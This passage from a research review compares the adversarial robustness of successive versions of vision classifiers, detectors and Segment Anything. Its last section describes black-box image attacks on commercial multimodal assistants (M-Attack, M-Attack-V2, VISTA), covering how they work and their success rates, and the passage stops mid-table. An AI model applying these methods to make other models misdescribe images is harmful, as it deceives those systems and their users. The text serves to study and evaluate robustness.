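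Several of the more accurate designs, including the transformer Swin-B (83.4% clean accuracy), lost accuracy faster than others as the perturbation budget grew. The older, plainer ViT was the most robust to larger perturbations, although its clean accuracy was only about 75% when it was trained on the standard ImageNet images alone.

The two studies disagree about whether more training data makes models more robust to attack. Both tested networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million pictures. Tang and colleagues found that this lowered robustness under their full set of attacks for both convolutional networks and transformers. Liu and colleagues found that it made ViT more robust and Swin less so. Their training settings and attacks differed, so it is hard to say which study is right about ViT. They agree that the extra pictures helped with unusual or damaged photographs.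 Swin-B's average accuracy over ten ordinary and unusual test sets rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, even though the same change to its training made it less robust to attack.

Liu and colleagues also gave some of the designs adversarial training, and the ranking changed. At 4/255, ViT-B had a robust accuracy of 49.7% and Swin-B 57.3%, while ResNet-50, a much older design, had 34.1%. A larger Swin did best, with 62.3%. Newer designs seem to end up more robust than older ones after adversarial training, but ordinary training doesn't show this advantage.

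The most direct test of numbered versions is more favourable to the newer ones. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) tested each model with three white-box attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all the models classified correctly. Accuracy here means the correct label is among the model's top five guesses.

| Model | Top-five accuracy | Average attack success rate |
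| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 93.45% | 73.33% |
| Inception v4 | 95.3% | 48.57% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 95.3% | 40.23% |
| MobileNet v2 | 90.29% | 97.63% |
| MobileNet v3, small | 87.40% | 92.27% |
| MobileNet v3, large | 91.34% | 91.10% |

The later version was more robust in both the Inception and MobileNet families. Seven years earlier, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had also reported that Inception v4 was more robust than v3, though by a much smaller margin. The small MobileNet v3 was slightly harder to fool than its predecessor, even though it is less accurate and has fewer parameters.

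But these attacks were probably weak. More than half of Juraev and colleagues' attempts on Inception v4 failed, although the PGD budget in the examples they show starts at 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Tang and colleagues' attacks broke more than 99.9% of a transformer's correct answers with a smaller budget. A short attack may need more steps on a deeper network. Juraev and colleagues also treat a longer attack time as a sign of robustness, citing 3.50 seconds on Inception-ResNet v2 and 1.91 seconds on Inception v3, but each step takes longer on the newer network because it has twice as many parameters and more than three times as many layers.

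Juraev and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training faster and more stable, made four VGG networks more accurate but slightly less robust. Accuracy rose by a little over one point in each network, while the success rate of a one-step attack rose by 3.93 points and that of PGD by 0.63. They suggest that batch normalisation may hide gradients, but this explanation seems backwards, since hidden gradients normally make attacks fail.

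### Thirty-six models and 22 billion images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers much newer models. They have 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to about 22 billion pictures. They include several generations of the same families: the first DINO and DINOv2, CLIP models with different training sets, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, learn from captioned pictures.

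The six tests are random shifts of colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent pattern laid over the picture, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, the noise and weather effects of ImageNet-C, and a set of drawings and other artworks. None of them uses gradients or is tailored to a particular model. The attack success rates below are averages over the six tests unless stated otherwise.

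The drops of 3.2 percentage points for ten times the training data and 13.4 for ten times the model size come from separate fits. But developers usually give larger models more data, so part of the apparent benefit of data really belongs to size. The study therefore also fitted both at once:

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}N$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate in per cent, $D$ the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters. For a model of fixed size, the amount of training data has almost no effect on the predicted rate. Going from 142 million images to 22 billion lowers it by just one point, whereas going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers it by 12.5 points.

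Individual models' rates can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. The formula predicts about 20% for the largest DINOv2, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of any model. The largest SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models came close to that after training on roughly 155 times as many images. The study attributes DINOv2's result to the careful selection of its training images. That may be right, but DINOv2 also differs from the others in its training method, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of the two.

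Four CLIP models of the same size but with different training sets show what the averages leave out. The last column gives the single change that fooled each model most often, which for all four was a pattern of circles at its highest opacity:

| Training set | Images | Average over six tests | Most harmful change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% | 83.0% |
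| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 77.3% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 24.0% | 87.7% |
| LAION and COYO (EVA-02) | 2 billion | 18.5% | 69.8% |

The model trained on DFN-2B does better on average than either MetaCLIP model but does worst against the circles. The study suggests that the filtering behind DFN-2B may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. The two MetaCLIP models are the closest this comparison has to an old and a new version. The newer one is better on average and against the circles, but a dense pattern of polygons fools it 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the older one. Even without access to gradients, an attacker who can choose the pattern would care about the one that fools the model most often.

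Newer models may owe some of their lead to having seen similar changes in training. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, the oldest design in the study, for three more passes with a light polygon pattern on half the pictures, then tested it on photographs of ten kinds of object under a denser, more opaque pattern. The extra training raised its accuracy from 26.2% to 87.2%, compared with 86.5% for a medium-sized DINOv2. Six people who took the same test stayed above 93%. The retrained network also coped with new shapes, but did much less well with new colours.

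The study recommends repeating the work with gradient-based attacks to see whether the trends hold. There is good reason to doubt that they will, because DINOv2 leads this comparison despite its known weakness against white-box attacks.

### Object detectors and transferred attacks

An object detector has to find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and label it. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the right objects in the right places and penalises false alarms. Attackers often try to stop the detector from drawing any box around an object.

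Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, compared 26 detectors on the same altered pictures. They computed the changes on a few older detectors, which served as surrogates, using EBAD, an attack that can combine several surrogates, with a budget of 10/255. The table gives the share of its mAP that each of six detectors lost, none of which had served as a surrogate.

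| Detector | Random noise | Attack from two surrogates | Attack from four surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, small version | 2.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet, large | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| GLIP, large | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

The newer detectors, in the last three rows, lost much less than Faster R-CNN or DETR. Nguyen and colleagues say these newer families all lost less than 10%, although their own results go up to 13.6% for one version of GLIP. The newer detectors are still weak on small objects. Under the strongest attack, Grounding DINO lost 14.2% on small objects and 3.5% on large ones.

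Some of these small losses may only reflect how much the targets differ from the surrogates. The small YOLOv3 in the first row, for example, is an old design, yet it lost about as little as RTMDet. It lost 43.4% when Nguyen and colleagues computed the attack on it directly, the largest loss among the seven detectors they tested this way. They conclude that robustness to white-box attacks is not correlated with robustness to transferred ones.

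In the same white-box test, DETR lost only 8.0% and GLIP 14.9%, which would seem to favour newer designs even under a fitted attack. But the attack fails several of the checks that Athalye, Carlini and their colleagues recommend:

- Pictures altered on another detector, RetinaNet, cost DETR 8.8%, slightly more than pictures altered on DETR itself.
- On Faster R-CNN, EBAD did more damage with one step (24.3%) than with ten (22.4%).
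- A different white-box attack with the same budget and number of steps cost Faster R-CNN 55.6%.

EBAD is designed for transfer attacks, so its poor performance as a white-box attack is unsurprising. The low figure for DETR is probably due at least as much to EBAD's weakness in this setting as to DETR's robustness.

### Patches against successive YOLO versions

YOLO is a series of fast detectors, popular for processing camera feeds in real time. Different teams released YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLOv12, so a higher number does not always mean a revision of the previous version.

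Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, made ten adversarial patches for each of 28 detectors, aiming to stop the detector from detecting people. The detectors belong to YOLOv7, v8, v9 and v10, the related YOLO-NAS family, and the transformer-based RT-DETR. The team optimised each patch over varying sizes, angles and colours to lower the detector's confidence.

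The team adapted the attack to each detector, changing which score the attack lowered. For YOLOv7, this was the highest score for the presence of an object, while for most of the others it was the highest score for any class. YOLOv10 produces two sets of predictions, so the attack lowered the highest score in each. The team then tested every patch on all 28 detectors.

Patches made using YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were the most damaging across the whole set of models. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, but not the small ones, were also the most resistant to patches made using other families. Within a family, larger detectors generally produced more effective patches. Results were similar on a second set of photographs, except that the patches were much more effective against YOLOv7.

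The newest versions were the most robust, but they also produced the strongest adversarial patches. Some of their apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from being tested against weaker patches. The large YOLOv10 models were tested against the weaker patches from older families, while the patches used against YOLOv7 included the strong ones from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10.

In the grid of results, patches from almost every other family hurt YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did, and much the same was true of RT-DETR. A patch made on the target detector should harm it most, so the optimisation evidently worked badly on these two families. Bayer and colleagues say that YOLO-NAS provides robustness against the patches, but a better-tuned attack might well remove that advantage.

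All 28 detectors, across every version, were sensitive to a plain patch of medium grey that needed no optimisation. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity comes from training, where the same grey often fills the gaps between pictures.

*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) compares two neighbouring versions of a traffic light detector under white-box attack. The patches are designed to hang directly below a traffic light and make the detector label a red light as green. Each patch is two to three times as wide as the light and has to work on all the pictures in a dataset, which is harder than altering one photograph.

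Pavlitska and colleagues attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 models trained on four collections of street scenes and found the YOLOv7 models slightly more vulnerable. They credit YOLOv8's better data augmentation and stronger regularisation, meaning measures that keep a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. They didn't test these causes separately, and the difference was small, so this is modest evidence of progress from one version to the next. (They also tried printed patches on a research vehicle.)

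### Repeated attack and retraining

A developer who learns of a patch can retrain the detector on it, and the attacker can then make a new patch for the retrained version. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, played out this contest on YOLOv10 for several rounds. In each round they:

1. optimised one or three patches against the current detector;
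2. trained a new version of the detector with patches pasted onto a quarter of the people in its training pictures;
3. measured both old and new versions with separate patches, made in the same way but kept out of the training.

The attack was refitted to each version. In half the experiments, training used only the latest patches, and in the other half it also used those from all earlier rounds.

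Retraining barely reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its average precision for people was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the contest and stayed at about 0.58 to 0.59 in the versions retrained each round on the single latest patch. Plain grey patches lowered it to 0.52, which gives a baseline for the effect of merely covering part of a person.

The defence achieved little when it used one new patch per round and kept none of the earlier ones. The optimised patches lowered precision by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Every retrained version did better than the original against the first patches, but the patches made in later rounds were on average much more harmful.

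Using three patches per round helped the detector against the newest patches, but each new version did worse against the previous round's patches than the version it replaced. Negative flips measure the same kind of decline for single inputs. Including all earlier patches in the training eliminated the decline.

Even then, attackers who refitted their patches kept part of their advantage. Bayer and colleagues conclude that retraining only partly restored the detector's performance and that adversarial training alone is not enough against such patches. Averaged over all the patches, they saw a tentative trend towards better performance in later versions, but they couldn't tell whether attackers or defenders would eventually win. They didn't tune the attack's settings, so stronger patches might exist.

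They also tested the patches on 21 released detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, none of which had been trained on patches. The patches carried over to these newer releases, but the results are averaged over all 21 detectors, so they can't show whether YOLOv12 is more robust than YOLOv9. When the defender trained only on the latest patches, second-round patches hurt the 21 detectors significantly more than first-round patches did. This matches what *Defense That Attacks* found for robust classifiers.

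Fitted comparisons are scarce partly because they take a long time. A single patch took about three and a half hours to make on a powerful desktop graphics card. At that rate, making one patch for each of 28 detectors would take about four days.

### Segment Anything

Segmentation models mark which pixels belong to an object. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) does this for whatever a user indicates by clicking on a point or drawing a box. Its successor, SAM 2, also follows objects through video.

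Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, ran the same attacks on both models. They count an attack as successful only if the resulting mask overlaps the original by less than half both when the model is prompted with a click and when it is prompted with a box. Overlap is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

Older attacks often fail under this definition because they target only one kind of prompt. An attack designed for clicks often leaves the mask from a box intact, and vice versa. Long and colleagues therefore designed a cross-prompt attack. They switched off the channels in SAM's encoder one at a time to find which mattered most for each kind of prompt, then altered the image to disrupt the channels that were important for both.

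These are the success rates at 16/255 after 20 steps. The older attack is the one designed for boxes, which did better than the one for clicks. COCO and VOC are standard photo collections, and SA-1B is the collection Meta used to train the first SAM.

| Pictures | SAM, older attack | SAM 2, older attack | SAM, cross-prompt attack | SAM 2, cross-prompt attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO | 35.7% | 18.5% | 60.2% | 32.8% |
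| VOC | 44.4% | 20.0% | 62.9% | 34.4% |
| SA-1B | 44.5% | 21.5% | 75.6% | 36.9% |

Both attacks succeeded about half as often on SAM 2 as on SAM, but the newer cross-prompt attack was stronger than the older one. On COCO, the older attack's success rate fell from 35.7% on SAM to 18.5% on SAM 2, while the cross-prompt attack reached 32.8% on SAM 2. Comparing the older attack on SAM with the newer attack on SAM 2 would therefore show hardly any improvement in robustness.

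The comparison under a single attack is the fairer one, provided that the attack suits both models equally well, which is uncertain here. Long and colleagues describe how they chose the important channels for SAM, but their main text doesn't specify whether they repeated the choice, or recomputed the altered pictures, for SAM 2. If they reused anything from SAM, the attack on SAM 2 was partly a transferred one and the real gap is smaller. The attack also succeeded less often on SAM 2 at smaller budgets. At 4/255 on SA-1B, the cross-prompt attack succeeded 20.4% of the time on SAM and 12.0% on SAM 2.

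These results do not cover SAM 3, the next release. An attack that works less well on one new version may work better or worse on another, so only testing SAM 3 could show whether the gain lasted.

Long and colleagues also made a more robust version of the first SAM by retraining just 512 parameters in its encoder on attacked pictures. On VOC pictures altered with the cross-prompt attack, the average overlap with the correct mask rose from 6.4% to 35.0%. The retraining also lowered the overlap on unaltered pictures when the user drew a box, from 87.1% to 80.9% on VOC and from 94.0% to 74.0% on SA-1B. The attacked pictures seem to have been prepared in advance on the original SAM, so the improvement would probably be smaller against an attacker who targeted the retrained model.

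## Studies of single model updates

Long and colleagues' retrained version of Segment Anything held up better under attack but produced worse masks on ordinary images. That loss was easy to see because they reported the two scores separately. Losses within a single score are easier to miss, because a new version can have higher average robust accuracy and still fail on images that the old version handled. Averages across whole model families can't reveal these failures, so the tester has to compare the two versions image by image.

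### Negative flips

Suppose testers attack 100 images, refitting the attack to each version. The old model withstands attack on 60 of them and the new one on 66 (the numbers are invented):

| | New version withstands | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version withstands | 52 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 26 |

The new version gained 14 images and lost 8, a net improvement of six. The average scores alone, 60 and 66, are consistent with any loss from 0 to 34 images.

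Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a measure of such losses on unaltered images. They call an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of such images in the test set:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\ne y_i\big]$$

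Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended this to attacked images:

$$\mathrm{RNFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x'_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x''_i)\ne y_i\big]$$

Here $x'_i$ is the result of attacking the old model and $x''_i$ the result of attacking the new one, both starting from the same image. In the example, the rate of robustness negative flips is 8%.

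Negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, can occur even when accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. Both had an accuracy of 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of images and correct errors on about as many. Replacing AlexNet with a much more accurate ResNet-152 still causes negative flips on 3% of images.

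Whether robustness flips matter depends on what the attacker can choose. An attacker who can use any error has fewer images to pick from after the update in the example (34 instead of 40), even counting the eight new failures. But the new failures matter to an attacker who has to use one particular input. Angioni and colleagues cite malware detection, where an update may let through a file that the old version caught.

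### Training a new model to keep the old one's successes

Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips with a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's scores. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss for the distance between the new and old models' scores, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. When they trained a ResNet-18 twice in the ordinary way, 6.44% of the images were negative flips. Their method, called focal distillation, reduced this to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Penalising the distance only on images that the old model got right was much less effective, with 5.25% negative flips.

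Averaging the scores of 16 networks for both the old and the new model reduced the rate of negative flips to 1.70%, but every prediction then takes 16 times as much computation. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, instead averaged the weights of the old and new models, which needs less computation. In their tests on text classifiers, this reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three.

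### Flips between robust classifiers

Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench and treated every pair as an old and a new version. They attacked each model separately on 2,000 images at ε = 8/255, using 50 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD with the DLR loss. In the table, the models are numbered from least to most robust, and the gains are calculated from the other columns.

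| Update | Old robust accuracy | New robust accuracy | Lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 to model 2 | 55.85% | 55.95% | 6.20% | 6.30% |
| Model 3 to model 5 | 58.45% | 59.35% | 6.30% | 7.20% |
| Model 5 to model 7 | 59.35% | 63.30% | 4.95% | 8.90% |
| Model 2 to model 7 | 55.95% | 63.30% | 2.50% | 9.85% |

All 21 updates to a more robust model lost robustness on some images, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test set. The first update in the table lost robustness on 124 images and gained it on 126, a net gain of two. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models, where updates with smaller performance gains had more negative flips.

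A developer who tests only unaltered images would miss almost all of these losses. In the CIFAR-10 test, less than about 0.03% of images were classified correctly by the old model under attack but misclassified by the new one even without an attack.

The flip rates are less certain than the existence of flips. An imperfect attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a flip rate can be wrong in either direction. If the attack misses an adversarial example for the old model, the tester may count a loss that never happened, and if it misses one for the new model, the tester overlooks a real loss. Model 7 is the 2019 record holder on RobustBench, which lists its robust accuracy as 59.53%. The attack in this study gave 63.3%, and the smaller sample explains only about one point of the difference. The attack therefore probably missed adversarial examples for a few per cent of the images,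 about as many as flipped.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

To reduce both kinds of flip, Angioni and colleagues combine distillation with adversarial training. Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), fine-tunes the new model by minimising

$$\sum_i\max_{x'_i}\Big\{\gamma\,L(y_i,f(x'_i))+\alpha\,D\big(f(x'_i),f_{\text{src}}(x'_i)\big)+\beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x'_i)=y_i\big]\,D\big(f(x'_i),f_{\text{old}}(x'_i)\big)\Big\}$$

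The distance $D$ is half the sum of the squared differences between two models' scores. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps the model close to $f_{\text{src}}$, the new model before fine-tuning, and so preserves its improvements. The third is the non-regression term, which pulls the model towards the old model wherever the old model is right. The weights of the three terms add up to 1. For each batch, the program finds altered images with a fast one-step attack from a random start, then updates the model's parameters.

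The third term should apply where the old model withstands every permitted change, but the formula requires only that the old model classify $x'_i$ correctly. Since the program computes $x'_i$ on the model in training, this tests the old model only with a transferred attack.

Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with three alternatives: simply replacing the old model, Yan and colleagues' method on unaltered images, and the same method with adversarial training added. They used ten CIFAR-10 updates and four ImageNet updates (at ε = 4/255) in which the new model was better on both clean and robust accuracy. These are the averages over the individual updates:

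| Test and method | Clean accuracy | Negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, replacement | 87.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues' method | 92.6% | 1.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, the same with adversarial training | 90.5% | 1.7% | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, RCAT | 89.6% | 1.9% | 60.5% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, replacement | 71.4% | 2.6% | 47.8% | 2.4% |
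| ImageNet, Yan and colleagues' method | 74.8% | 2.4% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet, the same with adversarial training | 71.0% | 2.9% | 47.8% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, RCAT | 71.8% | 2.2% | 49.2% | 1.9% |

Yan and colleagues' method gives the highest clean accuracy on both datasets and by far the fewest negative flips on CIFAR-10, but it greatly reduces robustness. In the worst CIFAR-10 case, 12 training passes over unaltered images raised the new model's clean accuracy from 87% to 95% but cut its robust accuracy from 59% to 16%. A developer who measured only clean accuracy and ordinary negative flips would have rated this update the best.

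RCAT avoids that collapse. On CIFAR-10 it removed about a third of the ordinary negative flips with almost no loss of robust accuracy. It also reduced robustness flips from 4.9% to 4.7%, but that drop is smaller than the standard deviation of about half a percentage point that Angioni and colleagues estimate for a single update. The ImageNet result is better evidence, because robustness flips fell in all four updates. In an earlier version of the paper, Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that RCAT only reduces the problem.

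The study also applied RCAT to the four ImageNet updates in sequence. At each update, between 1.6% and 2.0% of the images went from safe to vulnerable. Over the whole series, up to 7.2% could have become vulnerable.

They prove a theorem about this kind of training, with the non-regression term turned into a constraint. The learner picks the model with the lowest training error among those whose error on the old model's successes stays under a chosen limit. If the family of models is learnable in the usual statistical sense, the result approaches the best model that satisfies the constraint, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, the same rate as without the constraint. The theorem also holds for attacked images.

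The guarantee covers averages over one data distribution and one perturbation budget. It doesn't rule out flips, since the limit may have to be above zero, and it doesn't protect any individual image. It also assumes that training finds the best model and the worst permitted change to each image, but a one-step attack doesn't find that worst change.

### Fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune released models on their own pictures. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked how this affects the adversarial robustness of a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods and repeatedly attacked them during training, using 15 steps of PGD with a very small perturbation limit of 1/255.

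On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The early rise is unsurprising because the part of the network that assigns the new labels starts out random. The later fall is a regression and appeared with all seven methods. Li and colleagues attribute it to the fragile but predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

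Accuracy on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as clip art, rose and then levelled off, so a developer who tracked only this accuracy would have missed the loss of adversarial robustness.

Fine-tuning a model to resist a new attack can also undo its resistance to older ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes with a limited total size, then updated it three times, each time only on the newest attack. Warping shifts the positions of pixels slightly, and recolouring alters the colours. The table shows accuracy under each attack:

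| Latest training attack | Total change | Warping | Per-pixel | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total change | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Per-pixel | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Two updates after the model had learned to resist warping, it had lost almost all of that resistance. When Dai and colleagues instead trained each time on whichever known attack did the most harm to each image, the final model got 36.0% right under the worst of the four attacks, but the last update took 8.45 hours instead of 3.11. Sampling from all the known attacks and penalising large shifts in the model's scores achieved 34.9% in 3.35 hours.

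### Compression

Developers also compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes weights or whole filters, and quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. Researchers disagree about the effect on robustness. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes one study in which no model could be both highly robust and heavily pruned, and another in which pruning improved robustness. Weak attacks may explain some of the disagreement. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) re-tested methods for pruning robust models because flaws in the original tests had led to overestimates of robustness.

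*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested pruned networks with attacks computed on the original networks and found little change in accuracy. It concludes that pruning neither harms nor improves robustness, but the test shows only that pruning doesn't improve it much, because transferred attacks give an upper bound on the pruned networks' robust accuracy. The pruned networks could still be less robust than the originals, since attacks computed on them directly might succeed more often.

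Testing quantised models needs particular care because rounding inside a network can hide gradients. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, therefore attacked a simulated version with usable gradients, though their models decode brain signals, not images. One network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 22% and 24% in its original form, with half its weights removed, and when reduced to 8 bits.

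*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that reducing a Swin transformer to 8 bits lowered the success rate of one attack that places patches on images from 91.8% to 62.1%. But patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time on some networks reduced to 2 bits, so compression is not a reliable defence.

### Past attacks as a regression test

Software developers rerun tests for old faults after every change, to check that none has come back. Model developers can do the same with past attacks. They store each altered image with its correct label, its perturbation budget and the earlier versions' answers, then run the whole collection on every new version. This is quick because it doesn't require searching for new attacks. If the old version classified a stored image correctly and the new one doesn't (a negative flip), the result is conclusive, because the image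 itself fools the new version. The collection should include attacks that failed against the old version, since only those can become negative flips.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because the stored images were made to attack other versions and are only transferred attacks on the new one. For example, a collection built from one of Ding and colleagues' eight versions would have given another version a pass rate of about 81% on average, although their retraining wasn't meant to stop an attacker who has the current weights. The test becomes even easier if developers also train on the stored images, as happened with the first patches in Bayer and colleagues' contest.

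The collection also covers only known kinds of attack. Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which defenders counter a specific attack and attackers then find another. For example, after defenders used adversarial training against one-step attacks, attackers turned to multi-step ones. Dai and colleagues' first model would have done well on a collection of the attacks it was trained for, since it got 69.7% right under those, but it got only 2.1% right under warping.

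Developers can get more from the collection by storing the attack programs as well as the images, and refitting every program to each new version. Rerunning the warping attack on Dai and colleagues' classifier after the second update would have revealed the fall from 54.5% to 11.2%. Refitting takes far more computation than replaying stored images, and it still misses kinds of attack missing from the collection.

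## Black-box tests of commercial multimodal models

Outsiders cannot compute gradient attacks directly on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers keep the weights private and the models usually return only text. Most testers therefore compute altered images on open models and send them to the commercial one. These transferred attacks now fool some commercial models almost every time, but their success rate has risen in some newer versions and fallen in others. One attack fooled GPT-5 with at least 93% of images but GPT-6 Astra with only 40%. The same attack's success rate on Claude rose from 37% for version 3.7 to 85% for version 5.5.

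### How M-Attack works and what counts as success

That attack is M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Later studies rerun it on newer models, so it has the longest series of comparable results. The attacker chooses a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then alters the source until the model describes it as the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives an example in which GPT, Claude and Gemini all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

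M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. In each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop of both pictures and adjusts the source so that the surrogates represent the two crops more alike:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x+\delta)\big),\;f_j\big(\mathrm{crop}(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the source picture, $x_t$ the target picture, $\delta$ the change, and $f_1$ to $f_m$ the surrogate encoders. The cosine is 1 when an encoder's outputs for the two crops point in the same direction. The attack depends heavily on cropping the source. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, the attack fooled commercial models least often, even though the surrogates' outputs for the altered source were closer to those for the target.

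The tested model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model, the judge, rates how similar the two descriptions are. An attempt counts as a success if the rating is at least 0.3 out of 1, which is a lenient threshold. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised it to 0.5 for their own attack, success fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Li and colleagues also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had assigned to each target, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o mentioned at least one keyword for 82% of the altered pictures but all of them for only 13%. A success rate of 95% therefore means that the descriptions were usually at least loosely similar to those of the target, but often lacked its details.

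The usual budget for these attacks is 16/255, four times the ImageNet leaderboard's, and the changes are sometimes visible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick out the altered pictures from a mixed set. Participants identified 42% of the pictures altered by up to 16/255 and 27% of those altered by up to 8/255.

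### Results by developer and version

The 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, presents an improved attack, M-Attack-V2. In the original attack, consecutive crops pushed the pixels in almost unrelated directions. The new version averages over ten crops at each step, adds two pictures that resemble the target, and uses four CLIP surrogates.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, VISTA, concentrates its changes on the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answers. To find them, it covers one part at a time with a grey square and asks a model questions about the result. One variant questions an open model, Qwen3-VL, and doesn't use the commercial model until the final test. The other asks the commercial model 121 questions per picture, which costs about 15 to 21 cents.

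The table shows each study's success rates for M-Attack and for a newer attack, which is M-Attack-V2 in Zhao and colleagues' rows and the better available variant of VISTA in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's.

| Developer | Model | M-Attack | Newer attack | ε | Picture pairs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
| OpenAI | o1 | 94% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
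| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 95% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
| OpenAI | o3 | 67% | 81% | 16/255 | 100 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | 16/255 | 100 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | 100% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
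| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16/255 | 100 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | – | 16/255 | 100 | Li and colleagues |
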